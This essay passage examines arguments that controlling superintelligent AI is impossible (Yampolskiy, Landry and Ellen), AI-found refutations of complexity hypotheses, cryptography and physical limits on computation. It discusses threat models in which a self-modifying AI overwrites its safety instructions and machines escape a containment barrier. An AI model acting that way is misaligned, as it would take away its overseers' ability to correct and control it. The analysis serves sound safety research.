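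Another argument is that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this argument rules out predicting every decision. The city might not know which route a superintelligent navigator will choose and still be able to prove, within the model, that every route stays below 120 metres.

Yampolskiy also uses Rice's theorem, but the theorem doesn't rule out designing a particular program that engineers know how to verify. He accepts this in theory but argues that it is unlikely in practice. A leading machine learning conference drew more than 10,000 people, and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if the safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would have at most about a 9 per cent chance of building the first AGI, so the world would probably face a system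 that nobody had designed for safety. This estimate treats the first AGI as a random draw from the field's output. It is a forecast about researchers, and different hiring or laws could change it.

Yampolskiy made the comparison with perpetual motion in an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the show. Those extracted for Yampolskiy include the following:

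- A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
- Controlling a superintelligence permanently would amount to building a "perpetual safety machine".
- AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet malevolent people.
- A mistake that ends in extinction leaves no second chance.
- Guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more.
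- Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for systems that modify themselves.

Koçak and colleagues add an unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely.

Only the premise about perpetual motion states a physical impossibility, and the argument applies it to AI by analogy. Laws such as the conservation of energy rule out perpetual motion machines, but no known law rules out AI safety. The unstated premise is a fact about the past, and someone could have said the same about powered flight in 1900. The premise about certainty is true, but it applies to every belief about the physical world, including the belief that perpetual motion is impossible. Safety also doesn't require eliminating every bug, since a spelling mistake on the drone's display doesn't make the drone fly above 120 metres.

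A better argument is that control would have to be perpetual. If control fails with a probability of 1 per cent every year, the chance that it survives a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With any fixed yearly risk, however small, the chance of survival eventually falls to zero. But the risk need not be fixed. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 per cent, even over unlimited time. The risk might not fall that fast, or at all, if the systems keep becoming more capable. Whether it does depends on engineering and politics rather than mathematics.

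Self-modification raises a more technical difficulty. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. Yampolskiy quotes a worry that this could prevent an AI from proving that its successors are safe. The city can avoid part of the difficulty by keeping the checker fixed and requiring a new proof about the 120 metres for every new version of the program. People then have to trust the checker's axioms, but the AI doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. This only helps if the hardware blocks unproved versions, so it brings back the problem of the physical model.

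Koçak and colleagues also compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks gradual development and countermeasures will keep the risks manageable. They traced the disagreement to questions such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures, both of which a valid proof of impossibility would have settled.

### Machines that need different conditions

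The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that control of AI must fail in the long run because machines and living things need different surroundings. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, to which the researcher Remmelt Ellen contributed, summarizes Landry's argument for general readers.

The argument starts from the fact that software needs hardware, so an AGI has to keep making and repairing its own parts. According to the summary, the chemistry of life mostly takes place between −100 and 500 degrees Celsius, and that of silicon compounds between 500 and 3,000. Machines also do better without the oxygen and water that people need. The two would therefore have to live apart, behind a barrier that only the machines would be strong enough to maintain. The barrier would have to stay perfect for ever, because a single gap could let through something that multiplies until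 it has consumed all carbon-based life. The machines would also have no reason to maintain it, since people could offer them no labour, ideas or anything else of value in return.

On this view, programming the AGI to maintain the barrier would not help, because a system that keeps rewriting itself could overwrite the instruction, and because neither people nor the AGI could foresee all the effects of its actions. Landry and Ellen add an evolutionary argument they call substrate-needs convergence. Some machine parts will have side effects that help produce more parts like them. Those parts will become more common whether or not anyone intended it, and over time the machines will change the planet in ways that suit machines.

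People and silicon manufacturing need different temperatures, but they can share a planet. Silicon melts at about 1,414 degrees Celsius, yet people work a short distance from the furnaces that melt it. The summary's stronger point is that machines might compete with people for materials and energy, but that competition could end in many ways, including some in which both survive.

The demand for a perfect barrier resembles Yampolskiy's demand for software without bugs. It assumes that nobody could repair a pinhole or destroy what came through it. If there were ten barriers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a gap in a given year, the chance of all ten having gaps in the same year would be 10⁻²⁰. A shared design flaw could make the real chance far higher, but a better design might avoid that flaw.

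A commenter on the summary objected that the step about exchange only restates the problem of alignment, which is how to build an AI that cares about people. An AI won't care about people if nobody builds it to, but the argument doesn't show that building one that cares is impossible. Landry replied that alignment ultimately depends on how agents get and use energy, so agents with a common metabolism will tend to converge and those with different ones will drift apart. But soldiers in opposing armies have the same metabolism and are not aligned. A general tendency to drift would also not show that no design could resist it.

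The same commenter questioned the definition of AGI. The summary defines it as a machine that can expand itself and has "self-agency", meaning no limits on the decisions it makes. That definition almost directly implies that no instruction can bind the machine. The conclusion therefore covers only machines of that kind, which engineers have no obvious need to build.

The evolutionary argument does not depend on that definition. It rests on a real imbalance between a control system, which can measure and correct only some of the effects that machines have on their surroundings, and selection, which can act on all of them. But this imbalance doesn't show that the dangerous effects are among those that escape control. A crew can keep a leaking ship afloat without tracking every drop of water if they pump faster than it leaks. Selection also needs variations that pass from one generation of parts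 to the next, and digital systems can limit such variations by copying code with extremely few errors and discarding faulty copies. Landry and Ellen can answer that a learning system changes its code on purpose and that its hardware wears out. Whether correction could keep up with those changes depends on rates that nobody has measured.

Critics have replied that the argument shows at most a practical difficulty, and that proving control logically impossible would require deriving a contradiction from the idea of a machine that stays safe, which nobody has done. Supporters answer that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. It could be, but the case for restrictions would then depend on how likely control is to fail and how soon. A proof of logical impossibility would have made it unnecessary to estimate the likelihood.

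## When a supposed mathematical limit fell

Many of the limits people quote for computers are unproven. They are hardness assumptions, conjectures that no algorithm solves a given problem faster than a stated rate. In October 2026, two of the best known turned out to be false. An internal model at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, discovered a faster algorithm, which Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*.

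### Three numbers and three towns

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −7, −4, 1, 2, 5, 9 does, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. MIT lecture notes from 2014 describe the usual method, which starts by sorting the list. For −7, the method searches the remaining numbers for two that add up to 7, starting with the smallest and the largest. The sum −4 + 9 is too small, so it replaces −4 with the next number up, 1. Now 1 + 9 is too large, so it replaces 9 with the next number down, 5. Then 1 + 5 is too small, so it replaces 1 with 2, and 2 + 5 is 7. Each replacement rules out one number, so the search takes at most about n steps for each starting number and about n² for the whole list.

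The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places. Suppose the road from A to B is 4 km long, the road from B to C is 3 km, and the direct road from A to C is 9 km. The shortest route from A to C goes through B and is 7 km long. The textbook method takes each place in turn as a possible stopover and checks whether it shortens the route between any pair. With n stopovers and about n² pairs, this takes about n³ steps.

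According to the two hypotheses, no method could lower these exponents by any fixed amount ε > 0, so none could always solve 3SUM in about n^(2−ε) steps or APSP in about n^(3−ε). Over the decades, researchers had found small speedups, which the hypotheses allowed because the speedup factors grew more slowly than any power of n.

### Why researchers believed the hypotheses

The main evidence for the limit was that many people had tried to beat it and failed. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, drafted a list of reasons to believe in the limit about two years before the refutation and published it afterwards in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He put the failures first but commented that they were not mathematical evidence. He had a better reason for believing that P ≠ NP, which means that some puzzles whose answers are fast to check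 are not fast to solve. The Cook–Levin theorem shows that a fast method for one particular logic puzzle would give fast methods for all puzzles whose answers are fast to check. Gasarch wished for a similar theorem about 3SUM but doubted that there was one.

The limit had also been proved for restricted kinds of algorithm. An algorithm that learns about the numbers only by testing whether a weighted sum of three of them is positive, negative or zero needs about n² tests. That theorem is still true, but the new algorithm does other things with the numbers, much as the clerk with ten bins got around the sorting bound. There had already been a sign that the limit might not hold more generally, because roughly n tests are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, if each test may involve six numbers.

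The field of fine-grained complexity had grown up around such hypotheses. Its main tool is the reduction, a way of turning one problem into another. *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, by Vassilevska Williams and Williams, used reductions to show that a group of problems including APSP either all have methods with an exponent below 3 or all lack them. The group later grew to include the problem of comparing two tree diagrams, which biologists use to compare the folded shapes of RNA. For years, anyone who failed to speed up one of these problems could cite the presumed difficulty of APSP as the reason. Some researchers looked for safer assumptions. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, by Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, relied in 2022 on versions of the hypotheses that allow any real numbers as input. The new algorithm refutes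 those versions as well.

The refutation provides faster methods for problems equivalent to APSP or 3SUM. Other problems, such as finding three points on one straight line among n points in a plane, were only known to be at least as hard as APSP or 3SUM. The refutation does not provide a faster method for these, but it removes the reason for thinking that none exists.

### How the algorithm works

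The reductions turn both problems into a single counting task. There are N buyers, N sellers and D languages, with D much smaller than N, and the task is to count how many languages each buyer–seller pair on a given list has in common. If the list has N²/√D pairs, checking every language for every pair takes about N²√D steps. The alternative is to compute the full table for all N² pairs by fast matrix multiplication, which takes at least N² steps because the table has that many entries. Many researchers thought nothing could do substantially better. When D is at most N^(1/18), the new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than it would take to write out the table.

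It builds on a trick that Volker Strassen found in 1969. The ordinary way of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but Strassen's takes seven. Large matrices can be split into four blocks, those blocks into four smaller ones, and so on, so the trick saves work at every level.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams use a different identity, due to Arnold Schönhage, which does two jobs at once. One job is to multiply each of three numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ by each of y₁, y₂, y₃, which normally takes nine multiplications. The other is to compute p₁₁q₁₁ + p₁₂q₁₂ + p₂₁q₂₁ + p₂₂q₂₂, which normally takes four. Schönhage needed only ten for both. Put the p's in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 table P and fill in the rest so that every column adds up to zero. Do the same with the q's in a table Q, but make every row add up to zero. Then

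Σ (xᵢ + Pᵢⱼ)(yⱼ + Qᵢⱼ) − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁₁q₁₁ + p₁₂q₁₂ + p₂₁q₂₁ + p₂₂q₂₂,

where the sum runs over all nine combinations of i and j. The terms xᵢyⱼ cancel against the tenth product, and the mixed terms vanish because of the zero sums. Each of the nine products also contains one of the wanted xᵢyⱼ, along with some unwanted terms. The algorithm gets rid of these by setting certain inputs to zero.

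Repeating the identity on blocks within blocks produces a tree in which every branch splits into ten, with a single multiplication at each tip. The new idea is to skip every branch that leads only to pairs that weren't selected. One entry of the table depends on about D^1.66 tips, more than the D steps needed to check the languages directly, but it shares all but one of those tips with other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams counted the distinct tips required for the selected pairs and found about N²/D^(1/18), which is few enough to refute both hypotheses. A finer version of the argument raises the exponent from 1/18 to 0.063.

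The two had tried and failed to prune other matrix identities this way. Schönhage's identity has an unusually simple pattern, and Claude found that pruning works on it. Claude also verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. People had already proved the reductions, mostly to show that the counting task was hard. As Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out, a reduction from one problem to another also gives an algorithm for the first if the second turns out to be easy.

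### A saving of about one per cent

The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the work falls by a factor of n^0.0008 for 3SUM and n^0.0005 for APSP.

| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Saving at n = 1,000,000 | Size at which the work halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.1% | n ≈ 10³⁷⁶ |
| APSP | 3 | 2.9995 | 0.7% | n ≈ 10⁶⁰² |

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever have a list long enough to halve the work. A randomized version of the algorithm does slightly better, with an exponent of 1.998 for 3SUM, which saves 2.7 per cent of the work on a list of a million numbers. The older logarithmic improvements save far more in theory, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.

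Even these small savings disappear in practice, because the constant factors are, in Alman and Vassilevska Williams's word, "enormous". A conjecture about exponents can therefore be disproved without making any real computation faster. To give some idea of the scale, the condition on D requires N to be at least 4¹⁸ with only four languages, which means about 69 billion buyers and as many sellers. Better exponents and smaller constants may well follow, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams already have slightly faster versions that they left out as too complicated.

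The AI did not change mathematics either. The method would have solved 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps in 1970 if anyone had known it, so the hypothesis was always false. A threat model should therefore treat a hardness assumption as a prediction that an adversary will not discover a faster method. Gasarch suggests weaker hypotheses, such as that no method for 3SUM has an exponent below 1.5, while allowing that AI could refute those too.

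### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and P versus NP

A more important assumption fell three weeks later. The input to the 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", each with up to three true-or-false variables. The task is to determine whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which limits how much faster any method can be. Under ETH, there is a fixed c greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

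Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate refutations" of the ETH, which has now been proved false. OpenAI published a proof in the last week of October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies have versions of their proofs that passed the Lean checker. Two researchers soon wrote simpler proofs, and a month later Cook reported a further simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

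Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly 2 raised to the power n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for every positive c the method eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, it is still about 0.97 at a million variables. Older methods for 3-SAT take about 1.31ⁿ steps, and on the same assumptions the new method would be faster only when n has more than 160 digits.

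The result also refuted a stronger hypothesis, that no method for longer conditions can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ choices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had just listed it among the conjectures their own technique did not affect. But Fortnow warns that consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. The new method also does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

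These cases don't show that hardness assumptions in general are worthless. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow explained that researchers rely on them because they lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds. He named three that nobody could be completely sure of, but he thought none was likely to be disproved soon. Ten years later, AI had refuted one, the stronger version of the ETH, and proved another, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. OpenAI released that proof on 6 October 2026 as part of a set of results that settled 372 open problems. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), the AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given.

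P versus NP is still open. Proving that P = NP would take a method for 3-SAT whose running time is at most a fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰, and the new methods are nowhere near that fast. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that settling the question needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also said he had given up predicting what AI will prove next, after failing to foresee that within five years it would be finding proofs rather than just filling in their details. His belief that AI won't find the needed techniques on its own is reasonable, but a threat model shouldn't depend on it.

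### Ciphers with and without a proof

The difference between a proved limit and a hardness assumption matters most in cryptography. The one-time pad, a cipher that adds a random key to the message, has a complete proof of secrecy. Suppose the message is the digit 3 and the key is 8. The sum is 11, and the sender transmits only the last digit, 1. An eavesdropper who sees the 1 can't tell whether the message was 3 with key 8, 4 with key 7, or 0 with key 1. Each of the ten possible messages fits exactly one key, and all ten keys were equally likely, so seeing the 1 doesn't change how likely each message is, or P(message | ciphertext) = P(message). Claude Shannon proved in a 1949 paper that this holds for messages of any length.

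The proof makes no assumption about the eavesdropper's computing power. A superintelligence that tried every key would get every possible message, with no way to tell which one was sent. The proof holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message, and never reused. If the sender uses the same key for two digits, subtracting one transmitted digit from the other reveals the difference between the two original digits. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. A bank that wanted perfect secrecy would have to deliver as much secret key to its customers as it ever planned to send them in messages.

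Most systems therefore use short keys, often of 128 or 256 bits, for any amount of data. An eavesdropper who knows part of a message can then quickly check whether a guessed key is right, so these ciphers, like the drone's signed commands, rely on the unproved assumption that no attack is much faster than guessing. If P = NP, there would be a way to find the key in a time that grew only as a power of its length, though the power might be too large for the method to be useful. A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that these ciphers are safe, because it would show only that some puzzles are hard in the worst case, and a cipher is safe only if almost every key is hard to find.

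No widely used cipher depends on 3SUM. Even if one did, a similar improvement would barely weaken it, because cutting the exponent by the same proportion would only reduce a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys to about 2^255.9. A different discovery could do much more damage. Around the start of December 2026, according to a news summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page, Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Theoretical flaws may be as useless in practice as the new method for 3SUM, but no theorem rules out a practical use for them.

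### Does complexity theory put a ceiling on AI?

Some critics of AI risk have argued that hard problems will keep any AI from becoming much more powerful than people. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen reconstructs this argument from articles by the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. The argument is that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent get steeply harder as they get larger, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. It would therefore gain only slightly more than they do, and the long-run effects would be small.

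The arithmetic behind this is correct for some tasks. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps for n items, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. If the task takes n² steps, the same computer can handle about 32 times as many.

Branwen replies that the classifications usually describe exact answers in the worst case, which agents rarely need. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of a hard problem, yet researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 places that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Programs for satisfying logical conditions routinely handle more than a million variables. Fortnow expects that the new algorithm for 3-SAT will never beat these programs, even though its worst-case guarantee is better. Agents can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision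 follows barcodes on the floor.

Constant factors also matter, and complexity theory leaves them out. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one is a million times faster. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than people have, not fast solutions to every hard puzzle.

Small advantages can also add up. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with a leading program's rating of 3358 in 2016. By the standard formula, the program should score about 94 per cent of the points against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8 per cent of the time. But chess is a contest with a winner and a loser, and an advantage does not necessarily compound like this where people can cooperate or where progress depends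 on slow experiments.

Naam considers what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind rose with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70 per cent of the AI's own intelligence. Branwen answers that the AI could copy itself and get 100 per cent. The calculation also holds computing power fixed, whereas a capable AI could acquire more. Myhrvold's suggestion that hard mathematics will always leave work for people looks even weaker since AI began to settle open problems by the hundred.

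The reply can be pushed too far. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or people. A commenter on the LessWrong page for Branwen's essay objects that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it concerns typical cases and approximate answers. For example, the Unique Games Conjecture, now a theorem, implies that for some problems no fast method can always get within a certain factor of the best answer, unless P = NP. Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent", and that anyone who wants a tighter limit has to work it out for particular tasks and resources.

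The ceiling is probably most useful when the task is breaking a well-designed cipher. The cipher's designers try to make typical keys hard to find, not just the worst ones, and approximation doesn't help because a key that is 99 per cent correct is normally worthless. But an adversary who wants the message may not need to break the cipher. Branwen lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, including intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapping cables between data centres, and stealing keys. These would also work against a one-time pad.

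## Physical limits on computing and prediction

Complexity theory covers how many steps a computation takes but not the physical resources each step needs. Every computer is a physical object, so its steps require energy, time and space. Physicists can calculate the minimum amounts without knowing how the machine works, so these limits apply to a superintelligence as well as to a pocket calculator.

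### Heat, speed, storage and distance

Landauer's bound is the minimum heat a machine must give off to erase one bit of information. A memory cell can be modeled as a box containing one gas molecule, which stands for 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half. Erasing the cell means setting it to 0 regardless of what it held before. The machine does this by squeezing the molecule from the whole box into the left half, and squeezing a gas at a steady temperature gives off heat. Here the heat is at least kT ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

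The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the bound in 1961. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why a cleverer design would not get around it. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same later state, so when a machine erases a bit, the difference between 0 and 1 must remain somewhere. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, the surroundings get warmer.

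The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026). At Landauer's bound, that would power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Nobody knows how many erasures a brain performs, but a research note by the organisation Forethought, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), allows a rough guess. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and each operation at about ten erasures. Spread over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that makes 10¹⁶ erasures a second. On these figures, the brain's power supply could in principle support about 700,000 times as much computing as the brain does. Forethought estimates that the chips of early 2025 used about 3 million times as much energy per operation as the bound requires.

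A colder computer would use less energy to erase each bit. On Earth, refrigeration would cancel the saving, because moving heat from 3 kelvin to 300 takes about a hundred times as much energy as the heat itself. In deep space the computer would need no refrigeration, but a very cold machine can only get rid of its heat slowly.

The bound also applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output always determines its input and no information is lost. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that are reversible in this way. Lloyd concludes that computing needs no waste heat in principle, although every real machine makes errors, and erasing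 them produces heat.

Takahashi and Hayashi warn that a machine with an endless supply of blank memory could keep learning while giving off almost no heat. But someone has to prepare the blank memory, and once the machine has to reuse its memory, the bound applies again.

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of computation. In each step, a physical system changes into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this takes at least h/4E seconds, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. A system with one joule of such energy can therefore perform at most 6 × 10³³ steps a second. Sharing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly.

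Hans Bremermann had earlier derived a limit of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer by treating all of its mass as energy (E = mc²). Lloyd reports that critics faulted the derivation for misreading the uncertainty principle. The figure is still within a factor of four of the limit the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives for a kilogram.

Under the Bekenstein bound, a ball of radius R that contains energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Only a black hole reaches this limit. For one kilogram in a one-litre ball, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

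Distance causes delay. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel around the Earth's surface to the far side, and a three-gigahertz processor completes 200 million cycles in that time. An AI spread across the planet would therefore have to do most of its thinking locally. Brains also face this delay on a smaller scale. Even fast nerve signals, at about 100 metres a second, take 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

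### The best possible kilogram

Lloyd calculated what these limits would allow a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If it converted all its mass into energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Its temperature would be nearly 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would require an energy flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

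Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would not make it compute faster. The hole would have a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres and hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, although signals could cross it in about the time of a single step. It would perform at most about 10³² operations before evaporating after roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have, to know whether anyone could read the answer from its radiation.

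Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. By the estimate above, a brain performs about 10¹⁵, so the computer would be equivalent to 10²⁵ brains.

Landauer's bound makes even this machine seem far from achievable. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To avoid this, the machine would have to be almost perfectly reversible, and nobody knows how to build such a computer. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits. In a computer made of ordinary matter, the need to remove heat is likely to limit speed long before quantum mechanics does.

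### How many chips make a black hole?

An AI could also get more computing power by using more chips. Dan Roberts calculates the limit on this in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. A mass M becomes a black hole when it fits inside a radius of 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant. This radius grows in proportion to the mass, and so to the number of servers, while the radius of a pile of servers at constant density grows only as the cube root of their number. A large enough pile must therefore collapse. For 130-kilogram servers that each hold eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, Roberts finds that collapse comes at roughly 10³⁷ GPUs.

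This bound proves that unlimited computation is impossible, but it hardly restricts what an AI could do. The servers needed to reach it would weigh about 80 million times as much as the Sun, so builders would use up all the matter in the solar system first. Roberts finds no clear example of a feared power that would be out of reach with 10³⁶ GPUs but possible with 10³⁷. Roberts thinks the bound matters to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to those who think of it as a technology.

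Money would run out sooner. When Roberts wrote, a cluster for training a leading model cost about $100 million, and the next generation might cost $1 billion. About five more tenfold increases would raise the cost to the value of everything the world produces in a year.

### Why growth cannot reach infinity

Some mathematical models of AI progress reach infinity. They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design the next ones. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines what such a loop would need.

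In the usual model, capability A improves at a rate of kAʳ. If r is 1, A grows exponentially but stays finite. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity in the model on a particular date. For example, if r is 2, A starts at 1, and k is 1 per year, then A = 1/(1 − t) after t years. A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, 100 less than four days before the end of the year, and infinity at the end of the year.

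Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects this to happen. Physicists treat an infinity in an equation as a sign that the equation has stopped describing the system, and Ord reads these models the same way. Such a model could still be accurate for a while, possibly over a large range of capabilities.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but in practice one system has to finish building the next before the next can start work. Ord calls the time each round of building takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability remains finite however fast the gains grow. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

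A model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both conditions. Suppose AIs doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years in total, by which time the speed is infinite.

Whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time depends much more on how quickly the rounds of improvement shorten than on how much each round adds. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, even if every round multiplies it enormously. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, all the rounds together take about 100 years, and capability becomes infinite within that time even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

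No real process could meet the first condition, because a round of design takes at least one computational step and the Margolus–Levitin theorem sets a minimum time for each step. Practical minimums are far longer. In Ord's examples, an AI might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The quick rounds change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements soon.

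Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would be exponential while people do the research, then accelerate as AI takes over and the time between generations of AI falls. Once that time can fall no further, progress would settle into a faster exponential, and finally it would level off. Silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might each impose a ceiling below the one set by physics, and different explosions could stop at different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to share one star's energy for a long time, because travel to the galaxy's roughly 200 billion other stars is slow.

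Some measures could reach infinity without implying unlimited power. Engineers measure reliability by the average time between failures, which is infinite for a machine that never fails, even though its success rate is only 100 per cent. Ord warns that an infinite score on an AI test might mean no more than a perfect success rate.

Forethought tried to estimate how far away the limits are in terms of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

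| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹² times | AI could learn much more efficiently than a person does |
| Chip technology | About 10⁶ times | Chips that erase information get close to Landauer's bound |
| Chip production, on Earth | About 10⁵ times | Solar power multiplies energy supply by 3,000, and AI's share of it by 100 |
| Chip production, in space | About 10⁹ times more | Collectors capture all the Sun's output |

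Multiplied together, these give about 10²³ times as much effective compute using the Earth's energy, or 10³² times using all of the Sun's. Forethought presents this as a rough estimate and has limited confidence in it. The software figure is the weakest. Forethought assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times as many as a human lifetime of learning, and then adds between four and ten orders of magnitude for ways of improving on the brain. If training a model that capable took a thousand times less computing, the remaining room for better software would be a thousand times smaller, though still a factor of a billion.

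### The forecast horizon

More computing power doesn't supply missing information. Genewein and colleagues' table of limits includes those from Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein, but also ignorance and the finite precision of measurement, which restrict what any agent can predict or control. They also describe an upper limit on learning, set by AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every hypothesis a program could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates those weights as evidence arrives. No agent can do better on average across all the worlds those hypotheses describe, when those worlds are given AIXI's initial weights. Even AIXI has to gather evidence and makes mistakes while doing so. Real systems can only approximate it, because no computer could run it exactly.

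Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to argue that the best possible performance on some tasks is low. They respond to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the entire future. In a chaotic system, small errors in an observer's knowledge of the system grow exponentially and eventually ruin the forecast, so Laplace's intelligence would need perfect measurements.

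Suppose an error grows as e^(λt), where λ measures how chaotic the system is. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after a time of

(1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error).

The prediction horizon grows logarithmically with measurement precision, so instruments a million times more precise extend it by only ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ. A second millionfold improvement adds the same amount again.

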